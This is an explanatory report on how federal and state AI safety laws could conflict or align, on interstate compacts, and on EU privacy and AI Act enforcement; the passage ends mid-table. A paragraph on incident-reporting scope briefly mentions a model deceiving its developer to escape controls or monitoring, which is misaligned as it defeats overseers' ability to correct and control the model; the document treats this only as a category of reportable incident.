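No agency has to approve a state law as more stringent. The Department of Health and Human Services proposed in 1999 to issue advisory opinions on such questions, but it dropped the idea from the final rule in 2000. The department decides requests for exceptions on other grounds, such as preventing fraud. The federal rule applies until the department answers.

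Hospitals and other health care providers therefore make the comparison themselves and risk being wrong. Florida required nursing homes to give a dead resident's medical records to the resident's spouse on request. Several homes refused because they thought the federal rules allowed disclosure only to someone with authority to act for the dead person or the estate. The state cited them for breaking its law, and they sued. In *OPIS Management Resources v. Secretary* (2013), a federal appeals court sided with the homes, holding that the federal rules displaced Florida's law.

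Courts in different states can also give different answers. Defense lawyers in malpractice cases often want to interview the patient's other doctors informally. New York's highest court decided in 2007 that HIPAA didn't displace the state's practice of allowing these interviews, as long as the lawyers followed the federal procedures for getting permission. A year later, Georgia's highest court held that HIPAA did displace Georgia's law, because the federal rules gave patients more control over their information. The two state rules weren't identical, which may partly explain the different rulings.

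### One state law under both methods

Suppose Congress passes an AI safety act whose floor requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days and undergo a yearly audit by a licensed auditor. One state requires reports within 72 hours but an audit only every two years, by any auditor the developer chooses.

If Congress copied the financial privacy method, a developer could petition a federal agency for a decision. An agency that followed the FTC's reasoning would find that the developer could obey both laws by reporting within 72 hours and having the federal audit every year. Both parts of the state law would survive, although the state's audit rule would add almost nothing. The decision might take a long time, and the developer would be wise to follow the 72-hour rule until then.

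Under the health privacy method, the question would probably reach a court through an enforcement case. If the developer reported on the tenth day and the state sought a penalty, the developer couldn't argue that compliance was impossible. It could argue that Congress chose 15 days to let engineers contain an incident before writing about it, and that the state's deadline obstructs this goal.

If the judge agreed, the state could still win by showing that its rule was more stringent. The judge would compare one reporting rule with the other, so the state's weak audits wouldn't count against it. The comparison would be easy if the statute defined a shorter deadline as more stringent. Otherwise the judge would have to decide whether a quick, incomplete report protects the public better than a slower, fuller one.

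Trahan's floor might make it harder to avoid comparing how strict the state and federal laws are. As Broadband Breakfast describes it, the floor would override a weaker state law even if a company could easily obey both. Whether the state law survives then depends on how much of it is compared at once.

| What is compared | State's 72-hour reports | State's two-year audits |
|---|---|---|
| Each rule separately | Survive | Displaced |
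| The whole law, if faster reports matter more | Survive | Survive |
| The whole law, if stronger audits matter more | Displaced | Displaced |

The Clean Air Act uses a whole-law comparison for California's vehicle standards, so the state can trade a looser limit on one pollutant for a tighter limit on another. Such trades are easier to justify for pollution, because regulators can measure emissions and estimate their effects on health. Nobody can yet make a similar estimate for AI rules, such as how many audits would be equivalent to faster incident reporting. Comparing each rule separately seems more workable for AI, and it would leave developers with the stricter version of each duty.

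Even that method would work poorly in a true conflict. Suppose the state, worried about theft, prohibited developers from giving outside auditors direct access to model weights, while the federal act required it. Both rules would be meant to prevent a catastrophe, so a judge couldn't identify the more protective one without deciding whether a stolen model was more dangerous than a poorly audited one. Congress could reduce the problem by ranking its goals in the statute, or by giving the decision to an agency with technical staff and a deadline, as it did for chemical waivers.

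### California's option to accept a federal reporting rule

SB 53 leaves a similar comparison to California's Office of Emergency Services, which may accept a federal incident-reporting standard that is substantially equivalent to the state's own or stricter. The standard must come from a law, regulation or guidance document intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to require reports to California.

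A developer that wants to use the federal standard must declare its intent to the office. The developer then counts as complying with California's reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it breaks the federal standard, it also violates SB 53, so California's attorney general can seek a state penalty of up to $1 million. The developer can later withdraw its declaration and return to the state rule.

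Because guidance documents qualify, California wouldn't have to wait for Congress to act. A federal agency could publish voluntary reporting guidance, and state law would then bind any developer that chose to follow it for SB 53 purposes. The office doesn't appear to have designated any federal standard yet.

The June draft's 15-day reporting deadline matched California's, but equivalence also depends on which incidents a developer has to report. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the draft, unlike California's law, left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. The July bill added those cases. It was also broader than California's SB 53 on theft of model weights and loss of control, which it covered even when nobody was hurt. SB 53 covers such events only if they cause death or injury.

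The option covers only incident reporting. A developer would still have to publish and follow a safety plan under SB 53, even if it already had an equivalent federal plan. The option is therefore much narrower than preemption, but it avoids some of the problems with a floor. California can accept a federal rule without a lawsuit, and its own rule applies until then.

It would also keep some control if federal policy changed. If a later administration loosened the federal standard so that it no longer met the test, the office would have to revoke the designation. Developers would then have to follow California's reporting rule again, and SB 53 gives them no transition period.

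## Agreements among the states

SB 53 lets California accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own, but it has no similar clause for another state's rule. The two main ways for states to adopt common AI rules without waiting for Congress are to form an interstate compact or to copy each other's laws. Copying is easier, and three states have already done it for frontier models. However, it creates no body to settle later disagreements. A compact can create one, though it may then need Congress's approval.

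### When a compact needs Congress's consent

The Compact Clause of the US Constitution forbids a state to "enter into any Agreement or Compact with another State" without the consent of Congress. Read literally, it covers every agreement between states.

The Supreme Court read the Constitution's Compact Clause narrowly in *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893). The two states had accepted a surveyed boundary in 1803, and Virginia later asked the Court to discard it, partly because Congress had never expressly approved the agreement. The Court reasoned that states need Congress's consent only for agreements that increase their political power in a way that could interfere with federal supremacy, not for harmless arrangements such as draining a swamp on their shared border. Virginia lost because Congress had implicitly consented by using the boundary for decades to draw judicial and election districts.

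In *U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978), the Supreme Court applied this test to a commission that several states had created by compact to audit companies for them and propose uniform tax regulations. Companies facing audits argued that the compact was void because Congress hadn't consented. The Court disagreed, 7 to 2, because the compact gave its members no power they lacked on their own, each state could reject the commission's regulations, and any state could leave at any time.

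An AI compact with those three features probably wouldn't need consent, because states can already regulate frontier developers individually. This would be less certain if members couldn't leave or had to accept the commission's rules.

Congress consents by passing a law, and it has no deadline for doing so. Until it does, a compact that needs consent has no force, and each state's own law applies.

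### How the insurance compact works

States regulate most insurance in the United States, so a company selling the same life insurance policy nationwide traditionally needed approval from each state. The Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Compact lets it file once instead. States began joining in 2004, and the compact's commission marked its 20th anniversary in 2026, according to the Insurance Compact (2026).

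InsuranceNewsNet's *Delaware The 45th State To Join The Insurance Compact* reports that the compact's commission has adopted more than 100 standards, covering life insurance, annuities, disability income and long-term care. California and New York have not joined. New York's bill to join was still in a Senate committee in January 2026, according to PRIA's *Establishes the interstate insurance product regulation compact*.

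Two-thirds of the commission's management committee must first approve a new standard. The commission must also notify the insurance committees of the member states' legislatures. Two-thirds of the full commission, in which each state has one vote, must then approve the standard. It takes effect at least 90 days later.

The standard then has the force of law in every member state, but only for products that companies file with the commission, according to the compact's text in the Oregon Legislature's *ORS 732.820*. A company can still file directly with a state and follow that state's rules.

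A state's legislature can opt out of a standard by passing a law at any time, or its insurance department can opt out by issuing a regulation. To use a regulation, the department has to notify the commission within 10 business days of the standard's adoption and find that the standard wouldn't reasonably protect the state's residents. The standard applies in that state until the opt-out takes effect, although the commission can postpone it there while the department finishes its regulation.

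The insurance compact is stronger than the tax compact because its standards bind member states by default, whereas the tax commission's regulations had no effect in a state until that state adopted them.

### Amica v. Wertz

On 28 January 2014 the insurer Amica sold Martin Fisher a $500,000 life insurance policy that named Michael Wertz as the beneficiary. The policy excluded suicide for its first two years, as the commission's standard allowed, but a Colorado statute lets life insurers exclude it only in the first year. Fisher died by suicide on 12 March 2015, in the policy's second year, and Amica refused to pay.

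Amica asked a federal court to confirm that it owed nothing. The judge asked the Colorado Supreme Court whether the state's constitution allowed the compact, but that court declined to answer. In 2018 the judge ruled for Amica, though the result surprised him. Wertz appealed, and the federal appeals court asked the Colorado Supreme Court a similar question.

On 27 April 2020, more than five years after Fisher's death, the Colorado Supreme Court held in *Amica Life Insurance Company v. Wertz* that the legislature couldn't give the commission power to override a state statute. Under Colorado's constitution, only the legislature can make laws. It can let an agency fill in the details of a statute, but the agency can't contradict it, and the court saw no reason to give an interstate agency more power than a Colorado one.

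Amica pointed out that the legislature could have opted out of the standard. The justices replied that an opt-out works only for the future, so the invalid standard would still have applied until the legislature opted out. They also doubted that the legislature could always opt out in time, because a standard could take effect while it wasn't in session. For example, a standard adopted on 1 June 2027 could take effect on 30 August. Colorado's legislature normally sits from January to May, so it couldn't respond until 2028 without a special session.

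Amica had followed a standard that Colorado's own insurance commissioner may have voted for. But the commission's approval turned out to be invalid, so it didn't protect the company from a claim for the full $500,000 and another for acting in bad faith.

The law firm Squire Patton Boggs called the decision "stunning" in *Interstate Insurance Compact Dealt Blow in Colorado Decision* (2020) and thought it put the commission's standards in doubt, at least in Colorado. But the Insurance Compact survived, and its *2025 Annual Report* describes new and amended standards for group insurance.

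### What an AI compact could bind a state to do

*Wertz* would limit an AI compact most when two rules conflict. Suppose Colorado joined a compact whose commission required companies to keep records of AI decisions for three years, and the legislature later ordered companies to delete them after one year. If Congress had not consented to the compact, the Colorado statute would prevail, and a company that followed the commission's rule could be breaking state law. A rule that only specified which records to keep would probably cause no problem, because Colorado lets agencies add similar detail. Courts in other states could allow legislatures to delegate more.

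States could avoid the delegation problem by writing the rules into the compact, so that each legislature enacts them directly. But they would then have to pass matching amendments to change a rule. That would be slow, and an AI threshold such as 10²⁶ computing operations may soon need revision.

Even a rule written into an interstate compact may not bind a later legislature. In 1974 California joined the Multistate Tax Compact, which let companies choose a formula that gave equal weight to their property, payroll and sales in the state. In 1993 California passed a law requiring a formula that counted sales twice, and Gillette and other companies sued for refunds. In *Gillette v. Franchise Tax Board* (2015), the California Supreme Court held that the state could remove the choice. The court didn't consider the compact a binding agreement, partly because the compact's commission couldn't impose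 rules on members and any state could leave at will.

Because of those same features, the tax compact had not needed Congress's consent in *U.S. Steel*. States designing an AI compact would face a similar trade-off. If members keep enough freedom to avoid needing consent, a court may decide that they are also free to pass laws that conflict with the compact.

Congressional consent solves much of this problem by turning a compact into federal law, provided Congress could have legislated on the subject itself, as it could for AI. The compact then overrides conflicting state statutes, including later ones. West Virginia's highest court had held that the state couldn't delegate its powers to an Ohio River pollution commission under a compact Congress had approved. The US Supreme Court rejected that objection in *Dyer v. Sims* (1951).

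An AI compact that could override later state laws would probably need the consent of Congress. Congress might find it easier to approve a text that states had already negotiated than to write its own, but it can attach conditions. It approved a New England compact on milk prices in 1996 and let its consent expire five years later.

### Governors and the multistate working group

No state appears to have proposed or enacted an interstate compact on AI in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent effort came from the National Governors Association. Its chair, Maryland's Democratic governor Wes Moore, started a bipartisan group with Indiana's Republican governor Mike Braun to develop an AI framework, as Sloan (2026) reported in *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*.

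The governors published recommendations on 22 November in the National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026). They want a federal framework for national risks, with states protecting consumers, workers and children, according to Stanciuc's *‘Humans must stay in control’* (2026). That division of responsibility wouldn't resolve conflicts between two states' consumer laws.

State legislators had already tried a looser form of cooperation. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank funded mostly by the private sector, brought together more than 200 lawmakers from over 45 states in the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group. Senator James Maroney of Connecticut chaired its bipartisan steering committee, which included Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored Colorado's 2024 AI act.

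Members planned to release draft model laws by January 2025. But in their open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, they said that a draft by some members didn't imply endorsement by the others. The group could spread ideas and common definitions, but it couldn't bind a state to a shared text.

The committee members' own bills soon diverged. Virginia's governor vetoed Michelle Maldonado's in March 2025. Texas passed Giovanni Capriglione's that June, after he had dropped most of the bill's duties for companies using high-risk systems. Colorado later repealed its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

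The working group also lost its organizer, the Future of Privacy Forum, which withdrew on 25 February 2025 after critics of state AI laws made what it called inaccurate claims about its role. It is unclear how active the group has been since.

### How far copying has aligned the frontier laws

Copying other states' laws has worked much better for frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom described California's SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). New York's governor had complained that her state's original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to align it with California's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). OpenAI has endorsed this pattern as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls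 "reverse federalism" (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*).

Large parts of the three laws match almost word for word. They define a critical safety incident by the same four kinds of event, and they require a safety plan covering the same ten topics. But the states did not copy everything, and the differences go beyond Illinois's audits and the incident-reporting deadlines.

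| Clause | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Describes how the developer "approaches" each topic | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic | Same wording as California |
| Summaries of risks from a developer's internal use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
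| Machine-readable risk summaries for new models | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel at large developers | None in the act | Much the same as California |
| Disclosure statement filed with the state | None | Required, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day it is missing | Same penalty as New York |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |

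Illinois's legislators evidently borrowed from both earlier laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists internal whistleblower reporting among the act's distinctive features, but California's SB 53 already required the same monthly updates to employees who report a concern. The disclosure statement comes from New York, and Illinois apparently copied a drafting error with it. Both the New York State Senate (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly penalize operating a "large frontier model" without a statement on file, but neither act defines the term.

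As with the reporting deadlines, a developer can obey all three laws by following the strictest version of each clause. A harder case is a developer that has started a training run it expects to exceed 10²⁶ operations. California and New York cover this developer because their definitions include one that "intends to use" that much computing power. Illinois's definition omits those words, so it is less clear whether the developer must comply there before the run passes the threshold.

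States can also read identical wording differently. All three laws require a new transparency report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" model, but none defines the phrase. Each state's attorney general and courts will interpret it separately, and no joint body exists to reconcile any differences. State courts have already disagreed about how federal health privacy rules affect their own laws.

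The wording of the three laws may also diverge. California's Department of Technology must recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". If California raised its threshold to 10²⁷ operations, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ would no longer fall under SB 53 but would still fall under the other two laws. New York's regulator can also consider adding reporting and publication duties on its own initiative, a general power that the California and Illinois acts don't include. States that adopt California's vehicle emission standards must copy them exactly, but no such requirement applies to AI.

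States have also copied only a small part of one another's AI law. They enacted 109 AI laws in the first half of 2026 alone, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

A legislature could reduce the remaining differences without a compact by accepting compliance with another state's law as compliance with its own. None of the three frontier laws does this. New York could accept a safety plan that meets the current SB 53. If it agreed in advance to accept whatever California later required, it might face the objection that defeated Amica, because another state's legislature would be changing New York's law.

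## European privacy regulators and AI companies

Europe's privacy regulators have a joint body to settle what their shared law means, unlike American states that copy one another's AI laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, has applied in the 27 member states since May 2018 and also covers Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. National regulators enforce it, and they sometimes disagree about whether a company broke it or how much the company should pay. Developers train models on huge amounts of text and images about identifiable people, so the GDPR affected them well before the EU AI Act did.

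### How the regulators reach one decision

A company that handles personal data in several of these countries normally answers to one lead authority, the regulator of the country where it has its main EU establishment. Many technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for Meta, X and LinkedIn, among others.

The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned. If they raise objections that the lead authority doesn't accept, it must refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board. Each EU member state has one vote on the Board, while Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway take part without voting. Under Article 65 of the GDPR, the Board's decision binds all the regulators, and the lead authority then issues a final decision to the company.

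| Step | Time limit | What happens when time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Lead authority investigates and writes a draft | None for cases opened before April 2027 | The investigation continues |
| Other regulators object | 4 weeks | Silence counts as agreement |
| They object to a revised draft | 2 weeks | Silence counts as agreement |
| Board decides by a two-thirds majority | 1 month, or 2 in complex cases | A simple majority becomes enough |
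| Board decides by a simple majority | 2 more weeks | No fallback |
| Lead authority issues the final decision | 1 month | No fallback |

Under the four-week rule, a regulator that stays silent is bound by the draft, which is a form of deemed approval. But the longest step has no time limit, and neither do the talks between the first objection and the referral to the Board. Companies usually don't need permission to process personal data, so a company under investigation can keep doing so until a regulator or court orders it to stop.

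In exceptional circumstances, a regulator that thinks the lead authority is too slow can use Article 66 to order urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months. If it wants a lasting measure, it can ask the Board for an urgent decision, which is due within two weeks.

The Board has both refused and granted such requests. In May 2021 the regulator in Hamburg, where Facebook has its German office, banned the company from using WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes. The Board found no urgency that justified a final ban and asked Ireland's regulator to investigate. In 2023 Norway's regulator banned Meta's behavioral advertising for three months, and that October the Board ordered Ireland's regulator to extend the ban to all 30 countries.

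Most cases never reach the Board. The European Commission counted about 1,500 draft decisions by November 2023, and by the end of that year the Board had settled nine disputes over drafts.

### WhatsApp's fine, from 2018 to 2026

The WhatsApp case took 32 months to end in a fine, and about 29 of those months were spent in stages with no deadline. Ireland's privacy regulator opened its investigation in December 2018, after complaints about how the messaging service handled personal data. In December 2020 it circulated a draft decision that found WhatsApp hadn't told people enough about how it used their data and proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million.

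Eight regulators objected. After months of talks, Ireland referred the dispute to the Board on 3 June 2021. The Board ruled 55 days later, on 28 July. PPC Land reports that the Board required Ireland to find additional violations and substantially increase the fine. In August, Ireland set the final fine at €225 million, at least four and a half times what it had proposed.

WhatsApp challenged the Irish decision in the Irish courts and the Board's decision in the EU's General Court. The General Court dismissed the second case in December 2022 because it considered the Board's decision only a step toward the Irish one. The Court of Justice reversed that dismissal on 10 February 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *GDPR* (2026), WhatsApp could sue because the Board's decision left Ireland no discretion over the result.

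The Court sent the case back to the General Court, which doesn't appear to have ruled yet on whether WhatsApp broke the law. Ireland's regulator can't collect a contested fine until an Irish court confirms it, so WhatsApp didn't have to pay while it litigated, but it did rewrite its European privacy policy in November 2021.

The 2026 judgment gives companies a second court in which to challenge a fine that the Board has increased. That seems fair, since the Board may have effectively decided the case. But an Irish court and an EU court could then examine the same fine at the same time.

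### New deadlines from April 2027

The EU adopted a regulation in November 2025 to speed up cross-border cases. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*, but the law firm Matheson notes that it covers only cases opened after 2 April 2027. Current investigations into AI companies will therefore continue under the old rules.

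Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed in June 2025 to limit investigations to 12 months for simple cases and 15 months for others, with an extension of up to 12 months for the most complex. Ireland took 24 months to produce its WhatsApp draft, so it would have missed the 15-month deadline but met the extended 27-month one.

The regulation also sets common criteria for accepting complaints. MediaLaws' *New EU Procedural Rules for Cross-Border Cases* says these had varied with the country where a person complained. Missing a deadline doesn't appear to trigger an automatic result, whereas the European Commission's silence on a stricter national rule does under Article 114. The new deadlines may therefore put less pressure on a slow regulator than they seem to.

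### ChatGPT in Italy

A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so each national regulator can act against it on its own territory. OpenAI was in that position when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a ChatGPT data breach, Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy.

OpenAI blocked Italian users and negotiated with the Garante, which suspended its ban on 11 April, subject to conditions. ChatGPT returned at the end of the month. OpenAI had promised to make its privacy policy easier to find and to let Europeans refuse the use of their data for training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. OpenAI also introduced age checks. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the ban for these changes,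 which seems right given how quickly they followed.

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, opened formal proceedings against OpenAI on 26 January 2024. On 15 February, Ireland's regulator recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment, which made that regulator the lead authority. The Garante continued anyway, and on 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. It had found, among other things, that OpenAI started using people's data to train its models without first identifying a legal basis.

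OpenAI sued in Rome, which automatically suspended the campaign. In March 2025 the court also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the Garante had lost the power to make it.

The Garante had split OpenAI's alleged violations, sending the continuing ones to Ireland and keeping those it considered finished before Ireland became the lead authority. The judge, Damiana Colla, found no legal basis for the split. She relied on a 2019 opinion from the Board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a regulator has already adopted a final decision. If competence depended on whether a violation had ended, she reasoned, a court would have to examine the merits before it knew which regulator could act. She did not consider whether OpenAI had broken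 the GDPR.

Christakis and Monga argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) that the ruling may leave nobody able to punish what OpenAI did at launch. Italy has lost the power to do so, and they doubt that Ireland can gain it over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment.

The GDPR's text gives their doubt some support. A lead authority handles "cross-border processing", which the GDPR defines as processing in the context of a company's establishments in the EU. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT. But the Board's opinion explicitly covers a company that sets up its first EU establishment during a case, and transferring a case to a regulator that couldn't decide it would make little sense. Christakis and Monga suggest that the Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

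It's unclear whether the Garante has appealed. By March 2026 no other European regulator had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum, although several had opened investigations in 2023.

The same problem could arise with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with no EU establishment. Italy banned its chatbot in January 2025, and Christakis and Monga count a dozen European authorities investigating it in parallel. Under the Rome court's reasoning, DeepSeek could open an EU office, have it recognized a month before the first fine, and end every pending national case. Other countries' courts don't have to follow the Rome judgment, but it gives a company under investigation a reason to time the opening of an EU office strategically.

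### Why Meta paused its AI training for almost a year

Meta had a lead authority, Ireland's regulator, from the start. In March 2024 Meta told the regulator that it planned to train its language model on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. Users could object, but Meta wouldn't ask for their consent. On 6 June the privacy group noyb announced complaints in 11 countries, asking regulators to use their powers to act urgently.

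Meta postponed training AI on its users' personal data after a meeting with the Irish regulator on 13 June, according to *AI training with personal data on Instagram and Facebook* (2024), a notice from the Hamburg regulator, HmbBfDI. No authority had issued an order, so Meta had nothing to challenge in court and the pause had no set end date.

Ireland then asked the Board for a formal opinion on AI models, partly so that regulators across Europe would apply the same tests. The Board has up to 14 weeks for such opinions and issued Opinion 28/2024 that December. It made three main points:

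- A model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. The developer has to show that the chance of extracting someone's data from it is insignificant.
- A developer may be able to rely on its "legitimate interest" instead of asking for consent, if it needs the data and people's rights don't outweigh that interest.
- Unlawful training can make the later use of a model unlawful too, depending on the circumstances.

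The opinion gave regulators criteria without applying them to Meta or any other company. In *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*, Barczentewicz points out that the Board seriously considered only one user control, an opt-out. This helped Meta, because requiring consent would probably have excluded most of the posts it wanted.

Meta revised its plans and announced in April 2025 that training would start on 27 May. On 21 May, Ireland's Data Protection Commission published *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), which listed the improvements the regulator had obtained, including a simpler objection form, longer notice and filters on the training data. The regulator also required Meta to report by October on how well the safeguards were working.

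A German consumer group asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction. At the hearing on 22 May, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, said he would start an urgent procedure to stop Meta's AI training in Germany. *Meta could be asked by Hamburg DPA to pause AI training* (Brandstätter, 2025) reported that this could have suspended the training there for up to three months.

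The court refused the injunction the next day, accepting after a brief review that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. In *AI hot mess*, German law professor Pesch (2025) objects that the judges gave too much weight to the Irish statement, which was one page long and cited no articles of the GDPR. Her account of the hearing relies partly on two people who were there, one of them from the plaintiff's side.

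Fuchs dropped his procedure on 27 May, the day Meta began training. He had agreed with the other German regulators that a separate measure for Germany wasn't suitable, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information order*. He still objected to the training, and later told Computer Weekly that it should be stopped and that he expected the Court of Justice to decide the matter eventually.

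A Dutch foundation brought another challenge in a different German court that June, after training had started. In August the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein dismissed its application because the matter was no longer urgent enough.

Timing matters more for AI training than for most uses of data. Pesch notes that an objection covers only the future use of someone's posts. If the Court of Justice eventually sides with Fuchs, Meta may have to pay damages, but removing the posts' influence from a model already trained on them would be much harder.

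### Grok, AI agents and promises without orders

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has dealt with most AI training plans by negotiating with companies before launch. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this supervision as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. For example, LinkedIn told the commission in March 2025 that it planned to start training models on members' data in November, and the commission sent back a list of concerns and recommendations.

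X had already started using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot Grok when the regulator asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order in August 2024. X agreed to permanently stop using the data, and the case ended in September without a ruling on whether the training had been lawful.

A similar dispute arose in November 2026 over Grok Bot, X's AI agent, which collects information about third parties as it works for its users. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, citing POLITICO, reported that X had used this information for training and suspended the practice when the Irish regulator asked.

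Several companies had planned to train models on private emails and messages that their agents could read. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), released on 4 December, the Data Protection Commission said that such training would violate the GDPR and that it had obtained commitments that this wouldn't happen. It didn't name the companies or publish a formal decision.

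These promises came quickly and prevented harm that a later fine couldn't undo. But they don't bind other companies, and nobody outside the talks can easily check them. Other regulators also have less say, because their right to object applies to a draft decision, and a negotiated promise doesn't produce one.

### Does the system favor delay or prevent contradictory orders?

Critics often blame the system's slowness on Ireland. Pesch calls the Irish regulator "notoriously processor-friendly", meaning lenient toward companies that use personal data, and PPC Land argues that the rules reward companies for setting up there. The WhatsApp draft is good evidence of this leniency, but also shows that the other regulators can correct it. In a 2023 case about Meta's data transfers to the United States, Ireland's draft included no fine, but the Board's decision led to one of €1.2 billion.

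The complaint about delay is strongest for fines and final decisions. A company can usually keep using the data while regulators investigate, so it benefits from delay. Lead authorities cause only part of the delay. Luxembourg's regulator fined Amazon €746 million in 2021. A court there largely agreed that Amazon had broken the rules, but annulled the fine in March 2026 because the regulator hadn't properly assessed fault and proportionality.

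Delay hurt Meta because it had agreed to wait before training on European posts. Its new privacy policy was due to take effect on 26 June 2024, so it lost about 11 months of training while competitors kept developing their models. X also stopped using European posts for training within weeks once its lead authority went to court. In these AI cases, who gained from a slow decision depended mostly on whether the company was still using the data.

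The system has done more to keep regulators consistent than to make them fast. Fuchs and the Irish regulator disagreed about Meta, but Meta faced only one rule across Europe. Even so, the separate orders it avoided wouldn't have truly conflicted. Ireland allowed the training but didn't require it, so Meta could have obeyed a German ban by leaving out German users' posts.

Two regulators' orders would truly conflict if one required a developer to delete its training data because it had collected the data unlawfully, and the other required it to keep the same data so that people could find out whether they were in it. If the developer had a lead authority, that authority would draft a single decision, and the Board could settle any objections within about ten weeks of a referral. Article 65 provides no such procedure for a developer without an EU establishment, such as DeepSeek. That developer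 would have to challenge one of the orders in a national court and hope the court suspended it before the deletion deadline.

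## The EU AI Act's procedure for disagreements among regulators

Under the EU AI Act, if one country's authority restricts an AI system and another country's objects, the European Commission decides. Privacy regulators instead settle their disputes by a vote. Authorities have been able to use the AI Act's procedure since 2 August 2026, but none appears to have done so yet.

### Who enforces which part of the Act

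The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from AI systems, the finished products that may be built on them. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). National authorities can ask the Commission to act against a model but can't act themselves. Two countries therefore can't give a developer contradictory orders under these rules.

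National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, expanded the AI Office's supervisory role. The Office now supervises systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, developed the underlying model. It also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

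| What an authority wants to investigate | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A chatbot from the company that developed its model | AI Office |
| An AI feature built into a very large platform | AI Office |
| A hiring tool built on another company's model | National authority |
| An employer's use of a hiring tool it bought | National authority |
| A medical device with AI, unless it is part of a very large platform | National authority |

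A change of ownership can move a system from one supervisor to another. If a start-up builds a hiring tool on a licensed model and the model's developer then buys the start-up, the AI Office would take over supervision even though the software hasn't changed. The Act doesn't appear to name anyone to settle disputes over who supervises a system, so they would probably go to court.

A national authority that suspects a violation in a system under the AI Office's supervision must ask the Office to investigate. The Office has four months to announce an investigation or explain why it won't start one. The amendment sets no consequence for a late answer, and the system can stay on sale in the meantime.

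Staffing may limit how much the Office can do. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026 (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). On 1 September the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies (Mills, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, 2026).

When the AI Office investigates a system, it can make a company's promises legally binding. It must publish that decision, and it can reopen the case if the company breaks them. These binding promises are more dependable than the informal ones on AI agents that Ireland's privacy regulator obtained.

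### From a national ban to a decision by the Commission

The European Commission's *Article 79* and the European Commission's *Article 81*, pages from its online edition of the Act, give the steps and deadlines for systems under national supervision:

1. An authority has good reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, and finds that it breaks the Act. The authority orders the company to correct the system or take it off the market within 15 working days at most.
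2. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority must restrict or ban the system in its own country and notify the Commission and the other member states.
3. Other authorities and the Commission have three months to object, or 30 days if the system involves a practice the Act bans outright. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and authorities elsewhere must restrict the system too.
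4. If there is an objection, the Commission consults the authority and the company. It must decide within six months of the national notification, or 60 days for a banned practice.

If the Commission finds the measure justified, every member state must restrict the system. If it finds the measure unjustified, the country that imposed it must withdraw it.

Article 80 covers providers that wrongly claim an exemption. Some systems on the Act's high-risk list are exempt from most duties if the provider judges that they pose no significant risk. An authority that disagrees can order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. If the provider refuses, the authority must restrict the system, and the same rules on objections apply.

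Suppose a French company launches staff-management software in January 2028, after the high-risk rules for such software have started, and Spain's authority finds that the software breaks them. The last column shows the dates if the software instead read employees' emotions, which the Act generally bans at work.

| Step | High-risk rules broken | Banned practice |
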